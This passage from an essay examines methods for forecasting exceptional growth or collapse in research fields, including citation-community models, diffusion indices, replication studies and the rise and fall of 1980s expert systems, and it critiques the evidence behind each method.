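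A simpler baseline is to predict exceptional growth for every community at its peak. Among larger communities in 2013, 18% of those at their peak went on to grow exceptionally, and they made up 82% of all the communities that did, so this rule would have given an index of 17%. The four-part score does better, passing 25% in the same year, but the simple rule achieves much of that. Both figures cover only communities with at least 20 papers a year. When Klavans and colleagues included smaller ones, neither of their maps reached 25% in any year, which matters for anyone hoping to spot a direction while it is still small.

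Two features of the test also make the method look better than it is. Klavans and colleagues estimated the four weights from forecasts for 2013 and 2014, and the ten successes and failures above come from 2014. Overfitting is unlikely with only four weights and more than 160,000 observations, but they didn't test the method on later years. They also set the number of forecasts at one and a half times the number of communities that turned out to grow, which a forecaster could not know in advance.

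### What happened to the forecasts

Rahkovsky, Toney and colleagues (2021), in *AI Research Funding Portfolios and Extreme Growth*, applied nearly the same formula to a larger database that included Chinese-language literature. In tests on past years, the index was 17% for all communities and 19% for AI communities. The AI figure ranged from 8% to 43% depending on random differences in how the software grouped the papers. They thought the new database had sparser citation links, which made communities harder to separate and their growth harder to predict.

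In *An improved practical approach to forecasting exceptional growth in research*, Boyack and Klavans (2022) raised the index from 32.2% to 39.6% for 20,747 communities. They smoothed out yearly fluctuations in the indicators and forecast each of 26 fields separately. Their communities and database differ from those of Rahkovsky and colleagues, so the gap between 17% and 39.6% doesn't measure progress on the same task.

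The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), part of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, put the four-part model into its public online Map of Science. ETO's *Predicting Areas of Extreme Growth with the Map of Science* reports that only about 10% of the clusters the model flagged went on to see extreme growth. In the data ETO used to build a replacement, fewer than 9% of clusters saw extreme growth. If the rate among the clusters the old model covered was close to that, the model was barely better than picking clusters at random. ETO does not fully explain the poor result. The model's weights, estimated from 2013 and 2014 data, may have gone out of date, and the pandemic disrupted publishing in the years when many of the forecasts came due.

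The replacement is a neural network that uses 141 features of each cluster. ETO reports a large gain in predictive power, but it tested the network on held-out clusters from the same years as the training data, 2015 to 2022. That shows whether the network works for unfamiliar topics, but is weaker evidence of whether it will work in unfamiliar years. Its current forecasts cover 2026 to 2028, so nobody can fully score them before 2029. ETO's *Documentation* states that the tool adds new papers to existing clusters every month or so but doesn't regularly create new clusters, so papers in a new direction could be grouped with an older one for some time.

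Klavans and colleagues also published forecasts for AI in 2018. Their ten leading candidates were:

- generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which one network makes images and another tries to detect the fakes;
- intelligent fault diagnosis;
- convolutional neural networks;
- semantic image segmentation;
- deep computational models;
- image captioning;
- hate speech detection;
- ReLU networks, named after a simple function used inside neural networks;
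- few-shot learning;
- word embeddings, which represent words as lists of numbers.

They said they looked forward to scoring the forecasts once they had data through 2021, but they appear never to have published the score. The ten names therefore show only what looked promising in 2018 and aren't evidence for or against the method.

Later work shows why scoring forecasts would be difficult. Murdick and Klavans, using a differently constructed map, describe a 2018 research community that worked on editing images with GANs. By 2021 it had split into four communities, working on biometric security, video compression, filling in missing parts of videos, and the internal workings of the image generator. A forecaster could count that as the end of one topic or the start of four. Word embeddings raise a similar problem because they are now a standard component of language models, whether or not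 anyone writes papers about them.

Rahkovsky and colleagues made forecasts closer to alignment. They expected 161 of 600 AI clusters to grow exceptionally between May 2020 and May 2023, and interpretable machine learning ranked first among the general AI topics. Interpretability did become the largest safety topic at the leading machine-learning conferences in 2023. This is consistent with the forecast, but it is a single match, chosen afterwards, and the same method did poorly in the public tool. The 2020 cluster also included general work on explaining machine-learning predictions, much of it unrelated to safety.

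By 2026 Murdick and Klavans had switched to predicting how many citations a community's papers will receive on average. Their new model uses 28 features, including how quickly authors leave the community, and accounts for 67% of the variation between communities in its 2018 map and 73% in its 2021 map. Equations fitted to the 2021 map also explained 60% of the variation in the 2018 map. This shows that the pattern is stable, but it is not a forecast because the test runs backwards in time. They say the model can separate areas of higher and lower impact but can't identify individual breakthroughs.

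### Methods and results

The way researchers write about a topic may also indicate where it is heading. In *Predicting the Rise and Fall of Scientific Topics*, Prabhakaran, Hamilton and colleagues (2016) studied 2.4 million abstracts from 1991 to 2010 in biochemistry, applied physics, physical chemistry and neuroscience. They used 83,559 abstracts whose authors had labelled the sections to train software to assign each sentence one of seven roles: background, objective, data, design, method, result or conclusion. A second program identified 500 topics in each discipline from words that tend to occur together. They combined the two to measure how often authors presented a topic as, for example, their method or their result.

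They then grouped the topics by the shape of their popularity over the twenty years and kept those that clearly grew or declined. Given only the roles a topic played in its first five years, a statistical model predicted its group with 72.1% accuracy, compared with 56.1% for always guessing the larger group. Topics that authors presented as data (weight +6.38) or methods (+3.82) tended to grow, while topics they presented as results (−8.65, the strongest weight) tended to decline. In neuroscience, for example, stem cells grew and opioid drugs declined. Opioids appeared mostly as results and background from the start, while stem cells took on those roles only later.

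This fits Fujimura's account of portable packages, since when a topic appears as a method, people are using it to study something else. That makes a topic's use as a method more interesting than the age of a community's papers for anyone trying to identify lasting directions. Prabhakaran and colleagues suggest that topics presented as results are at the height of their popularity and have less room to grow.

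The 72.1% is less impressive than it sounds, because the task left out topics that stayed roughly flat, which was the most common outcome. In physical chemistry, 329 of the 500 topics stayed roughly flat, 127 declined and 44 grew. A funder has to judge all three kinds, and to use the model would need to know beforehand which topics would grow or decline. The twenty-year trend that the model was predicting also included the first five years. Prabhakaran and colleagues compared their model only with guessing, so it is unclear how much it would add to checking whether a topic had grown during its first five years.

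Results also varied by discipline in a version of the test that used both the first and the last five years. In biochemistry, accuracy was 81.0%, compared with 56.3% for always guessing the larger group, but in applied physics it was only 83.3%, compared with 81.6%. The link between methods and growth is a reasonable clue, but it needs testing in each discipline where someone wants to use it.

### What a growth forecast leaves out

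Klavans and colleagues consider three to four years the best range for their method. They expect it to do worse beyond five years because research communities reorganize faster than one would think. A doctoral student who chose a topic based on such a forecast could still be working on it after the forecast period ended. Nobody has shown that these methods can tell funders what will matter in ten years.

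Growth is also a poor test of quality, because a bandwagon and a lasting direction can both grow quickly at first. None of the four parts of the score measures whether findings replicate or whether anyone outside the community uses them. The part based on papers in leading journals comes closest, but editors follow fashions too. Much of the work on nature-inspired optimisation, for example, consists of algorithms modelled on the behaviour of wolves, bats or fireflies. The 2014 forecast that this topic would grow was correct, but that doesn't settle specialists' complaint that many of these algorithms are old methods with new metaphors.

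Forecasts can also help cause the growth they predict. Rahkovsky and colleagues present theirs as a tool for funders deciding which areas to support. If funders back the communities forecast to grow, researchers will follow and publish there, and the forecasts will look more accurate even if the topics were no better than the alternatives. AI safety has few large funders, so a popular forecast could have a considerable effect on which topics grow.

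These methods are even less informative about decline. Klavans and colleagues say they have no indicators for when researchers will stop joining a community or start leaving it, and little idea why this happens. Forecasting a collapse requires other evidence, such as whether the papers citing a topic come from a widening range of subjects or from the same small group.

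## Narrow circles of citation before a collapse in attention

A few laboratories that keep citing one another can produce a high citation count even if nobody else has tried the work. In *Limited diffusion of scientific knowledge forecasts collapse*, Kang, Danziger and colleagues (2025) examined whether such narrow attention tends to precede a sudden loss of attention. They followed 28,504 biomedical subfields up to 2019, covering nearly 1.9 million papers and more than 80 million citations.

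### The diffusion index

Diffusion is how far the papers citing a topic lie from it. To measure this distance, Kang and colleagues mapped biomedical papers with software that places documents with similar words near one another. They made one map of subject matter, treating each paper's standard medical subject labels as its words. They made another of social ties, treating each paper's list of authors as its words, so papers by the same people, or by people who share collaborators, lie close together. Each map, or embedding space, has 100 dimensions and holds more than 26 million papers.

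The distance between two papers is 1 − cos *θ*, where *θ* is the angle between their positions as seen from the centre of the map. Kang, Danziger and colleagues (2023) give an example in their preprint of the same title. A 2013 review on measuring the renewal of heart muscle cells cites a 2001 experiment on regenerating heart muscle with bone marrow cells. The two papers share only 13% of their combined labels, but their cosine similarity on the subject map is 0.844, so the distance between them is 0.156. The map can place them close together because it also takes into account which labels tend to occur with the same other labels.

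The software locates papers less precisely by author than by subject. When Kang and colleagues gave it a paper's subject labels and asked for the nearest paper, it found the right one 92% of the time. When they gave it the author list instead, it did so 65% of the time, partly because it cannot tell apart papers by the same team.

The diffusion index for a subfield in a given year is the average distance between its papers and the papers that cited them in that year or the previous one. One index measures distance in subject matter and another measures distance in social ties. Kang and colleagues compared each subfield only with others of the same age in the same year, since distances tend to grow as science expands.

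The subfields came from an earlier study of leading American life scientists. Each consists of one paper that such a scientist published between 1970 and 2002, plus the papers that PubMed, the main database of medical literature, listed as most similar to it. A typical subfield had about 100 papers by 2019.

### Defining a collapse

A subfield collapses when its citations fall unusually fast by its own standards. If *c*(*t*) is the number of citations the subfield receives in year *t*, the two-year change is

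Δ(*t*) = *c*(*t*) − *c*(*t* − 2),

and its standardised value is

*z*(*t*) = (Δ(*t*) − average Δ) / standard deviation of Δ,

with the average and standard deviation taken over the subfield's whole life. Suppose a subfield's citations usually rise by 10 over two years, with a standard deviation of 50. If they suddenly fall by 130, *z* = (−130 − 10)/50 = −2.8.

Kang and colleagues set the cut-off at −2.64, below which the lowest 0.5% of yearly values fall. They also required later values to be below zero on average, so that a single bad year would not count as a collapse, and excluded subfields whose citations peaked in 2019, the last year of data. Because a subfield has dozens of yearly values and needs only one below the cut-off, 4,480 subfields, or 15.7%, counted as collapsed. Stricter cut-offs of 0.25% and 0.1% reduced the number to 2,297 and 918.

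Slow declines don't count as collapses, and the decline of fullerene research was probably a slow one. The difference might matter less to a doctoral student choosing a topic than to a statistician.

### Stem cells and immunotherapy

Kang and colleagues first tried the index on two well-known papers. One, from Piero Anversa's group in 2002, supported the idea that the heart has many stem cells that could regenerate its muscle. The other, from 2000, was an early study of how tumours might use a natural brake on immune cells to escape the immune system. It helped lead to modern cancer immunotherapy, two of whose pioneers, Tasuku Honjo and James Allison, won the Nobel Prize in 2018.

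| | Cardiac stem cells | Cancer immunotherapy |
|---|---|---|
| Citations by the end of 2019 | 887 | 2,469 |
| Share received in the first five years | 55.4% | 11.6% |
| Correlation of subject distance with time since publication | 0.029 | 0.482 |
| Correlation of social distance with time since publication | 0.005 | 0.470 |

After five years, the stem cell paper had about 490 citations and the immunotherapy paper about 290, so ranking them by citations would have favored the wrong one. Over time, papers citing the immunotherapy study came from increasingly distant teams and subjects, but those citing the stem cell study did not. According to the preprint, the stem cell paper was probably the unusual one, because the distance to citing papers generally grew over time among the most cited 5% of papers from 1980, 1990, 2000 and 2010.

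The contrast illustrates the index but is poor evidence for it, because Kang and colleagues chose both papers knowing how they had turned out. The stem cell case also involved fraud. In October 2018, Harvard Medical School and Brigham and Women's Hospital recommended retracting more than 30 of Anversa's papers because of falsified or fabricated data. A more direct warning came in 2004, when an outside team reported in *Nature* that blood-forming stem cells do not turn into heart muscle cells in damaged hearts, so a funder who read that paper had less need of an index.

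### Low diffusion and the risk of collapse

Kang and colleagues analyzed the 28,504 subfields with a survival model, which medical researchers use to estimate how long patients live after a diagnosis. Here, a subfield survives until it collapses. For each year of age, the model calculates the share of surviving subfields that get through that year, then multiplies these shares together. If 99% get through the first year and 98% of those get through the second, 97% survive both.

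By age 20, 77.5% of subfields in the lowest tenth for social diffusion had avoided a collapse in attention, compared with 86.3% of those in the middle and 90.9% of those in the highest tenth.

Other differences between the groups could explain this, such as size or age. Kang and colleagues therefore also fitted the equation

log(*p*/(1 − *p*)) = effect of age + effects of last year's diffusion and other features,

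where *p* is the chance that a subfield collapses this year. The other features included its size, its growth, its past citations and whether any of its papers had been retracted. A rise of one standard deviation in social diffusion changed the left-hand side by −0.277. Going from one standard deviation above the average to one below therefore multiplies the odds of collapse by e^(2 × 0.277) = 1.74, an increase of 74% (95% confidence interval 44% to 111%). The same fall in subject diffusion raises the odds by 50%.

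These are relative increases in a small yearly risk. If a subfield with high diffusion had a 0.5% chance of collapsing this year, a similar one with low diffusion would have just under a 0.9% chance.

Recent popularity was a much stronger predictor. Of two otherwise similar subfields with the same total citations, the one with twice as many citations in the last two years had almost seven times the odds of collapse. Part of this difference follows from the definition of collapse, because a subfield's citations have to rise before they can fall sharply. All five versions of the main model include diffusion, so it is unclear how much worse a forecast based only on citation counts would be.

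Kang and colleagues think social diffusion matters more than subject diffusion because a close-knit group shares assumptions, methods and sometimes materials, and its results may depend on them in ways nobody has noticed. A treatment for breast cancer, on the other hand, is no worse for being irrelevant to heart disease. The explanation is reasonable, but the ranking behind it depends on how one draws the subfields. The preprint repeated the analysis with other boundaries, and its coefficients imply the following increases in the odds of collapse:

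| How the subfields were drawn | Low social diffusion | Low subject diffusion |
|---|---|---|
| PubMed's similar papers (main analysis) | 74% | 50% |
| Same, with each paper in only one subfield | 39% | 44% |
| Nearest papers on the subject map | 27% | 68% |
| Nearest papers, with subfields twice as large | 43% | 78% |

Low diffusion raised the odds of a collapse in every version, which is good evidence that the association is real. But the 74% is the highest of the four estimates for social diffusion, and subject diffusion was the stronger predictor in the other three versions.

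### How good is the warning?

Suppose a funder flags every subfield in the lowest tenth for social diffusion. Applied to 10,000 subfields, the survival figures at age 20 give:

| Social diffusion | Subfields | Collapsed | Did not collapse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest tenth (flagged) | 1,000 | 225 | 775 |
| Middle | 8,000 | 1,096 | 6,904 |
| Highest tenth | 1,000 | 91 | 909 |
| Total | 10,000 | 1,412 | 8,588 |

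A flagged subfield was 1.6 times as likely to collapse as one picked at random. But only 225 of the 1,000 flagged subfields collapsed (a precision of about 22%), and the flag caught only 225 of the 1,412 collapses (a recall of about 16%).

The critical success index, a measure used by weather forecasters, is 225/(225 + 775 + 1,187), or 10%. Flagging every subfield would score 14%, so the rule does worse by this measure. The comparison is a little unfair, since flagging everything would not help a funder choose between subfields, but it does show how little of the risk is in the lowest tenth.

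Even these figures overstate the warning's strength, because Kang and colleagues re-ranked the subfields every year. A subfield could be in the lowest tenth at age 8 and in the middle at age 9. The 77.5% therefore describes a hypothetical subfield that spends all twenty years in the lowest tenth, whereas a funder usually checks only once. Spread evenly over the twenty years, the risk is about 1.3% a year for the lowest tenth and 0.7% for the middle, so a subfield flagged once is somewhat more likely to collapse the next year, but a collapse is still very unlikely.

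Nobody could have issued the warnings at the time, either. Kang and colleagues built both maps from papers published up to 2019, so the distance between two teams in 1995 partly reflects collaborations that began later. They also defined a collapse by comparing each year with the subfield's whole life, including later years. A fair test would build the maps from papers published up to some date, flag subfields, and then count the collapses that followed.

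At this precision, most flagged subfields are not about to collapse, so it makes more sense to pay an outside laboratory to repeat a subfield's main result than to close the subfield. The replication costs little and is informative whether or not the subfield later collapses.

### Elite scientists, late entrants and grants

Subfields were more likely to collapse if elite scientists had written a larger share of the subfield's papers. Kang and colleagues defined these scientists by their funding, citations, patents, prizes or membership of the national academies. The association is statistically clear but small. In a typical subfield, elite scientists wrote about 15% of the papers, and the model gives a 15.7% chance of collapse by 2019. If their share is one standard deviation higher, about 28%, the chance rises to 17.9%. Subfields where more of the NIH money went to an elite scientist's collaborators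 were also slightly more likely to collapse.

Kang and colleagues interpret this as a sign that other people tried and failed to extend the elite scientists' findings. The data fit equally well with nobody else having tried. Researchers may avoid a topic that a famous laboratory dominates, and *The Paradox of Collective Certainty in Science* (2024) cites some evidence of this. After an eminent life scientist died early, long-standing collaborators contributed less to the field and people who had never worked with the scientist contributed more.

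Collapsed subfields were also less likely to be useful in medicine. Kang and colleagues compared them with similar subfields that had survived to the same age, using an NIH score that estimates how likely a paper's findings are to reach clinical research. The odds of collapse were 40% lower at the top of the scale than at the bottom. This fits the idea that outside use protects a subfield, although the score only predicts use.

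Five years after a subfield collapsed, late entrants (authors active in it within two years of the collapse) averaged 3.0 fewer papers than earlier entrants. After ten years, they averaged 4.8 fewer. Kang and colleagues suggest that the collapse may have damaged their careers. But earlier entrants are probably more senior, and senior scientists tend to publish more whatever happens to their topic. Comparing early and late entrants in subfields that did not collapse would separate the two explanations.

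After attention collapsed, papers in 83% of the subfields still acknowledged new grants, with a median of six grants per subfield. In the preprint's analysis that assigned each paper to only one subfield, the share was 68% and the median two, so some of those grants belonged to neighbouring subfields. New grants had peaked about seven years before the collapse and were already falling. Kang and colleagues projected from that earlier trend that new grants would stop three years after the collapse, but grants fell more slowly than projected.

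The forward projection deserves little weight because it extends a fitted curve beyond its data, and a curve that bends downwards will reach zero quickly. Funders had begun to withdraw years before citations collapsed, so the lag applies to the last grants, not the first doubts. Some of those last grants may also have paid for good work. Kang and colleagues point out that the Anversa scandal hurt careful researchers who had found reproducible ways for heart tissue to regenerate.

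Slow withdrawal can still be expensive, and in medicine it can put patients at risk. The College Fix's *NIH spent 500 million on research linked to faked results*, a secondhand account of a 2022 Reuters investigation, reports that at least 5,000 people had taken part in studies of adult cardiac stem cells over twenty years. That figure covers the whole field, including studies that may not have relied on Anversa's results.

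### Narrow communities and unreliable findings

A collapse in citations doesn't directly show whether the findings were true. *Centralized scientific communities are less likely to generate replicable results* (Danchev, Rzhetsky and Evans, 2019) tested more directly whether findings were true. It collected 51,292 published claims that a particular drug raises or lowers the activity of a particular gene in human tissue. It compared them with a large set of experiments in which robots tested thousands of drugs, regardless of what had been published. A claim replicated if the experiments showed an effect in the same direction.

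Overall, 55.6% of the claims replicated, compared with 50.3% expected by chance. Among claims where the robots' results held across different cells and doses, 60.4% replicated. Claims with support from several papers replicated more often, so repetition in the literature is some evidence that a claim will replicate.

Claims supported by several papers were more likely to replicate when those papers came from different authors. For 2,493 such claims, Danchev and colleagues measured how far a few authors dominated the papers on each claim. The odds of replication were 64% lower for the most centralised communities than for the least centralised. The study also measured social independence, which is high when the papers on a claim have few authors in common. The odds were 6.3 times as high at the highest level of independence as at the lowest. Claims studied only by a centralised community were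 about as likely to replicate as claims with a single supporting paper, even when many papers supported them.

Two papers with an author in common also agreed more often on the direction of an effect, 98.9% of the time compared with 88.9% for papers with no author in common. Some of that extra agreement must come from shared methods or a reluctance to contradict oneself, since the claims of overlapping teams were less likely to replicate.

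The robots' results contain errors too, and the comparison checks only the direction of an effect. Outsiders may also prefer to work on claims that already look solid, which would make independent teams look better than they are. Even so, the study adds to the diffusion index by linking narrow communities to false findings as well as to lost attention. James Evans is an author of both studies, though, so the two results are not fully independent.

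A third study from the same circle, Kang's (2024) dissertation *The Structure of Knowledge Diffusion in Sciences and Consequences*, placed the trials from 1,962 Cochrane reviews, which pool the evidence on medical treatments, on the map of co-authorship. Trials by socially close teams agreed with one another more. Distant researchers were more likely to challenge a statistically significant result. When an early result showed no effect, follow-ups by researchers close to the original team tended to find one. Even randomised trials, which have strict rules to prevent bias, seem to be somewhat influenced by the group that runs them.

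Popularity can make findings less reliable even without a close-knit group. *Large-Scale Assessment of the Effect of Popularity on the Reliability of Research* (Pfeiffer and Hoffmann, 2009) compared more than 60,000 published statements about interactions between yeast proteins with experiments that tested nearly all protein pairs. The study looked for two effects. First, competing researchers might adjust their analysis until a result appears, which would make each statement less reliable. Second, if many groups test the same false idea, one will eventually get a positive result. If each test has a 5% chance of a false positive, twenty independent tests of a false idea have a 64% chance of at least one.

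Both effects appeared, but the second was about ten times as large. Pfeiffer and Hoffmann's equations imply that if both proteins in a pair are ten times as popular, the odds of confirming a single statement about them fall by about 9%, and the odds of confirming an interaction that appears at least once in the literature fall by about 60%.

Even so, claims repeated often in the literature were more reliable than rare ones. The large experiments confirmed up to 40% of interactions that had appeared more than 50 times, compared with 8% of those that had appeared fewer than three times. A popular protein attracts many claims, and the ones that few people repeat are often wrong. The same probably applies to a popular research direction, where one striking result among dozens of attempts deserves less trust than one that many groups have reproduced.

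Pfeiffer and Hoffmann acknowledge that some unconfirmed interactions may be real but too minor, or too dependent on particular conditions, for the large experiments to detect. Popular proteins may have more of these because people have studied them in more detail. That would weaken the estimate, but it seems unlikely to account for the whole difference.

### Where the index may fail

Kang and colleagues tested the index only in biomedicine, where papers carry standard subject labels and a single database covers most of the literature. In a plain-language summary, also titled *Limited Diffusion of Scientific Knowledge Forecasts Collapse*, they suggest trying it in other sciences. Anyone applying it to alignment, where much of the work appears outside journals, would have to build the maps and repeat the tests.

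*Forecasting Conceptual Diffusion in Science* (2026), a newer study of quantum computing, offers partial support. It tracked pairs of concepts and found that those with more varied surrounding citations later spread across more fields. A pair's tendency to reinforce itself predicted little once overall growth was taken into account. In mature biomedical literature, by contrast, topics could sustain themselves. These findings are about how ideas spread, not how they collapse, but the difference between fields is a reason to doubt that one threshold for diffusion would work in all of them.

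The choice of subfields is another limit, because each began with a paper by a scientist who was, or would become, successful enough to count as elite. The index may work differently for topics started by unknown researchers, whose work is less likely to attract premature enthusiasm.

Citations may also collapse because a method has been absorbed into standard practice and researchers no longer cite its source. Absorbed methods have usually spread widely first, so absorption is less likely to explain a collapse after low diffusion. The flag missed five out of six collapses, and some of those may have been successes.

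The most serious problem for a funder is that new ideas usually start in small groups. Kang and colleagues say that small, dense networks may be crucial for starting risky projects. The immunotherapy paper's early citations came from closer teams and subjects than its later ones, so the evidence distinguishing it from the stem cell paper took years to accumulate. Comparing subfields of the same age helps only a little, because good and bad ideas both start slowly. Low diffusion is more worrying in a topic that already has many citations, several years of work and a result that outsiders could have tried to repeat.

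## Expert systems from the 1960s to the 1990s

An expert system is a program that stores a specialist's knowledge as explicit rules and uses them to reason about particular cases. In the 1980s banks, oil companies, computer makers, universities and armed forces all adopted expert systems, yet enthusiasm for them collapsed within a few years. The case is unusually well documented, with dated figures for rules, sales, conference papers and surviving systems.

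### How the rules work

An expert system has two parts. The knowledge base holds IF–THEN rules about a subject, and the inference engine, a general program that knows nothing about the subject, decides which rules to apply. MYCIN, a Stanford program of the 1970s, used such rules to diagnose blood infections and recommend drugs. Here are three invented and medically simplified rules in its style:

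1. IF the patient recently had bowel surgery, THEN the infection probably came from the gut (0.8).
2. IF the infection came from the gut, and the bacterium is rod-shaped, and it grows without oxygen, THEN it is probably *Bacteroides* (0.7).
3. IF the bacterium is *Bacteroides*, THEN recommend a drug that kills it.

MYCIN worked backwards from the question. To use rule 3, it had to identify the bacterium, which led it to rule 2, and the first condition of rule 2 led it to rule 1. No rule could establish whether the patient had had surgery, so MYCIN asked the doctor.

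Suppose the doctor says yes and the laboratory confirms the bacterium's shape and growth. Rule 1 gives a certainty of 0.8 that the infection came from the gut. The engine multiplies the certainty of rule 2's least certain condition, 0.8, by the rule's own certainty, 0.7, which gives 0.56 for *Bacteroides*. If a separate rule supports the same conclusion with 0.4, the total rises to 0.56 + 0.4 × (1 − 0.56), or about 0.74. These numbers are the expert's estimates of how strongly the evidence supports a conclusion, not frequencies measured in patients.

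Specialists can often make good decisions without being able to explain how, so a "knowledge engineer" had to draw the rules out of them. According to the historian Thomas Haigh's column *How the AI Boom Went Bust* (*Communications of the ACM*, 2024), the engineer interviewed the expert, drafted rules, ran them on test cases, traced each mistake back through the chain of rules and asked the expert what to change. Edward Feigenbaum, who led the Stanford work, claimed that a few hundred well-chosen rules were enough to match a professional.

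Rules also affect one another, because one rule's conclusion can be another's condition. A system with 750 rules has about 281,000 pairs, and one with 6,200 has about 19 million. Most pairs never interact, but an engineer who adds a rule has to find the ones that do. MYCIN's builders already had this trouble. According to the course notes *Advanced Information Systems*, they found it so hard to trace which rules had caused a wrong conclusion that they added a second expert system, TEIRESIAS, to help doctors correct the first.

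### From DENDRAL to XCON

Feigenbaum built his first system, DENDRAL, in the 1960s with the geneticist Joshua Lederberg. It worked out the structure of a chemical compound from its formula and measurements of its fragments. MYCIN followed, and in 1979 Victor Yu and colleagues published a test of it on ten cases of meningitis. Eight specialists rated the treatments proposed by MYCIN and nine people, without knowing who had proposed which. They accepted MYCIN's choices 65% of the time, compared with 42.5% to 62.5% for five members of the Stanford faculty. MYCIN was only two ratings out of eighty ahead of the best of the five, so the test shows that it was about as good as a specialist on these cases.

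Hospitals never adopted MYCIN for routine care. One reason, according to *Implications for AI Research* (Senator, 2026), is that diagnosis is a small part of a doctor's work, so automating it saves little time.

XCON, originally called R1, was the system that convinced companies. John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon University designed it for the Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC). DEC's customers chose computer parts from a long list, and some orders lacked an essential component or combined parts that would not work together. XCON checked each order, corrected it and worked out where the parts should go. Several earlier attempts to automate the job had failed. McDermott reported in *The Formative Years* that the program had been in regular use since January 1980.

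Time's *Putting Knowledge to Work* puts the savings at $25 million a year, and Haigh reports that DEC claimed more than $40 million for XCON and a related system. DEC also sold AI hardware and software, so it had a reason to advertise the success.

XCON also required substantial upkeep. DEC received it with about 750 rules, and Stephen Polit, a DEC engineer, recounts in *R1 and Beyond* that the company could not simply run it as delivered. DEC's staff needed about a year, and much help from Carnegie Mellon, to take over maintenance. XCON had about 1,000 rules by then, 2,500 by about 1984, and 6,200 by 1987.

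DEC kept changing its products, and Wright (1993) cites DEC's estimate that 40% to 50% of the product knowledge changed each year. At the upper figure, 6,200 rules would need about 3,100 changes a year, or twelve every working day. By 1989 DEC employed 59 technical staff to maintain its expert systems. Even if each cost $100,000 a year (an assumed figure), the total would have been about $6 million, well below the savings DEC claimed. Upkeep therefore didn't make XCON a bad investment, but it meant that a company needed a problem as expensive as DEC's for the method to save more than it cost.

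### Japan's plan and the response to it

In 1982 Japan's government began the Fifth Generation project, a ten-year programme to build parallel computers that would reason with logical rules and let people use ordinary language. Feigenbaum, who cofounded three AI companies, campaigned in the United States to present the project as an economic threat and called for a national effort like the space shuttle programme. Britain started the Alvey programme and Europe started ESPRIT. In 1983 the US military research agency DARPA launched its Strategic Computing Initiative, promising Congress military applications such as self-driving vehicles.

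Governments were copying one another, much as people do in an informational cascade. The American and European programmes responded to Japan's plans before any Japanese machine had produced results. Haigh adds that Strategic Computing assumed existing expert systems, language software and computer vision would be ready for large-scale use once hardware improved. Nobody tested that assumption until the money had been committed.

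Companies joined too, and one founder recalled that a new expert-system firm seemed to appear every week. Some sold shells, which are inference engines without rules, so customers could add their own. Others sold Lisp machines, expensive workstations with processors designed to run Lisp, the programming language most AI researchers used.

### The fall

DARPA abandoned its self-driving land vehicle at the end of 1987 and later moved its computing funding towards numerical supercomputing. Its speech recognition work had gone well, and the vehicle research it had funded at Carnegie Mellon became a foundation for later work, but DARPA had promised far more. The Fifth Generation project ended in 1992 with working prototypes but no successful line of commercial machines.

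Lisp machines lost their market because general-purpose workstations from companies such as Sun sold in much larger numbers and improved faster. The shells failed because they came without rules, which left customers to bear the main cost of an expert system, acquiring the rules. Companies that had bought expert systems to do without scarce experts then had to hire AI experts, who were also scarce, to maintain them.

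Sales figures give a less dramatic picture than the word "collapse" suggests. In Cutter Information Corp.'s *Where Does the U.S. Expert Systems Market Stand Now?* (1990), a trade newsletter, the editor Paul Harmon estimated American sales of the tools for building expert systems, and compared them with what he had forecast a year earlier:

| Type of tool | Sold in 1988 | Forecast for 1989 | Sold in 1989 |
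|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-sized (personal computers and workstations) | 3,500 | 7,000 | 4,500 |
| Mainframe | 175 | 400 | 237 |
| Lisp-based | 900 | 1,100 | 970 |

All three categories grew, but all missed their forecasts. Vendors' total income from tools rose from about $68 million in 1988 to at least $80 million in 1989. These are rough estimates from vendors who were increasingly reluctant to talk, but they suggest that income was still growing two years after many firms had gone under. The industry was always small. Its American tool income in 1989 was about twice the yearly savings that DEC claimed from two systems.

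Harmon's forecasts also show how an insider can misjudge a market. He predicted that generic Lisp tools would all but disappear in 1989, and later marked this as correct although his own estimate showed sales rising by 8%. In January 1990 he announced that "the AI winter is over" and expected prosperous years. He also predicted that people would soon say "knowledge-based systems" instead of "expert systems".

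"Expert" and "knowledge" both became less common in paper titles at a yearly conference on deployed AI applications, so a switch from the first word to the second can't explain the decline. Senator counted the words in the titles. From 1989, the conference's first year, to 1993, 53 of the 108 accepted papers used one of them, assuming that none used both. From 1994 to 1996 the figure was 14 of 51, and ten of those 14 used "expert". The conference was also shrinking, from 30 papers in 1989 to 16 in 1993.

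At the main research conference of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the phrase went out of use much earlier. Senator found eight titles with the word "expert" in 1980, nine in 1982, six of the 19 papers in the expert-systems category in 1983, and two of six in 1984. By 1989 the phrase no longer appeared in the titles. The organisers kept changing the categories, so the numbers aren't strictly comparable, but they suggest that researchers were moving to other questions just as companies were starting to use expert systems. *A Survey of Operational Expert Systems in Business (1980–1993)* found 440 business systems in use, and 97% of the papers describing them had appeared since 1986.

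### How many winters there were

Histories of AI usually describe two "AI winters", one from about 1974 to 1980 and another from the late 1980s. In an earlier column, *There Was No 'First AI Winter'* (2023), Haigh disputes the first. The standard account blames a critical report for it, which the mathematician James Lighthill wrote for a British research council in 1973. But the Association for Computing Machinery's special interest group for AI grew from 1,241 members in 1973 to 3,500 in mid-1978, far faster than the association as a whole. Books also used the phrase "artificial intelligence" more often through the decade.

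Membership measures interest, which can rise even while grants are cut. Haigh accepts that a few elite laboratories may have suffered. In 1973 Congress barred DARPA's predecessor, ARPA, from paying for research without a direct military use, which hurt places such as MIT and Stanford most. People from those laboratories later wrote most of the memoirs, so their bad years may have come to be remembered as the whole field's. When a field depends on one funder, a change in that funder's rules can harm its research and may also distort its later history.

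Haigh does accept the second winter. In Google's count of words in books, "expert systems" was as common as "artificial intelligence" at its peak in the late 1980s, and then fell faster. By 2010 "artificial intelligence" appeared less than a third as often as at its peak. He warns that this describes only the English-speaking world, since AI publications and funding in South Korea rose steadily through the late 1980s and early 1990s. Some of the fall also came from relabeling, because researchers who revived neural networks used names such as machine learning and pattern recognition for their work.

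### What became of the early systems

Word counts in books can't show whether people kept using the programs. For *Early Expert Systems* (1995), T. Grandon Gill took a 1987 catalogue of commercial applications and traced a large group of the systems by telephone. By 1992 about a third were thriving, and most of the others had fallen into disuse or been abandoned. That is equivalent to losing about a fifth of the remaining systems every year.

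Gill found that most of the short-lived systems ended mainly for managerial reasons, not because of technical or economic failure. Users did not accept the system, its developers left, nobody managed the move from development to maintenance, or the company's priorities changed. This suggests that a working demonstration is weak evidence that a method will stay in use.

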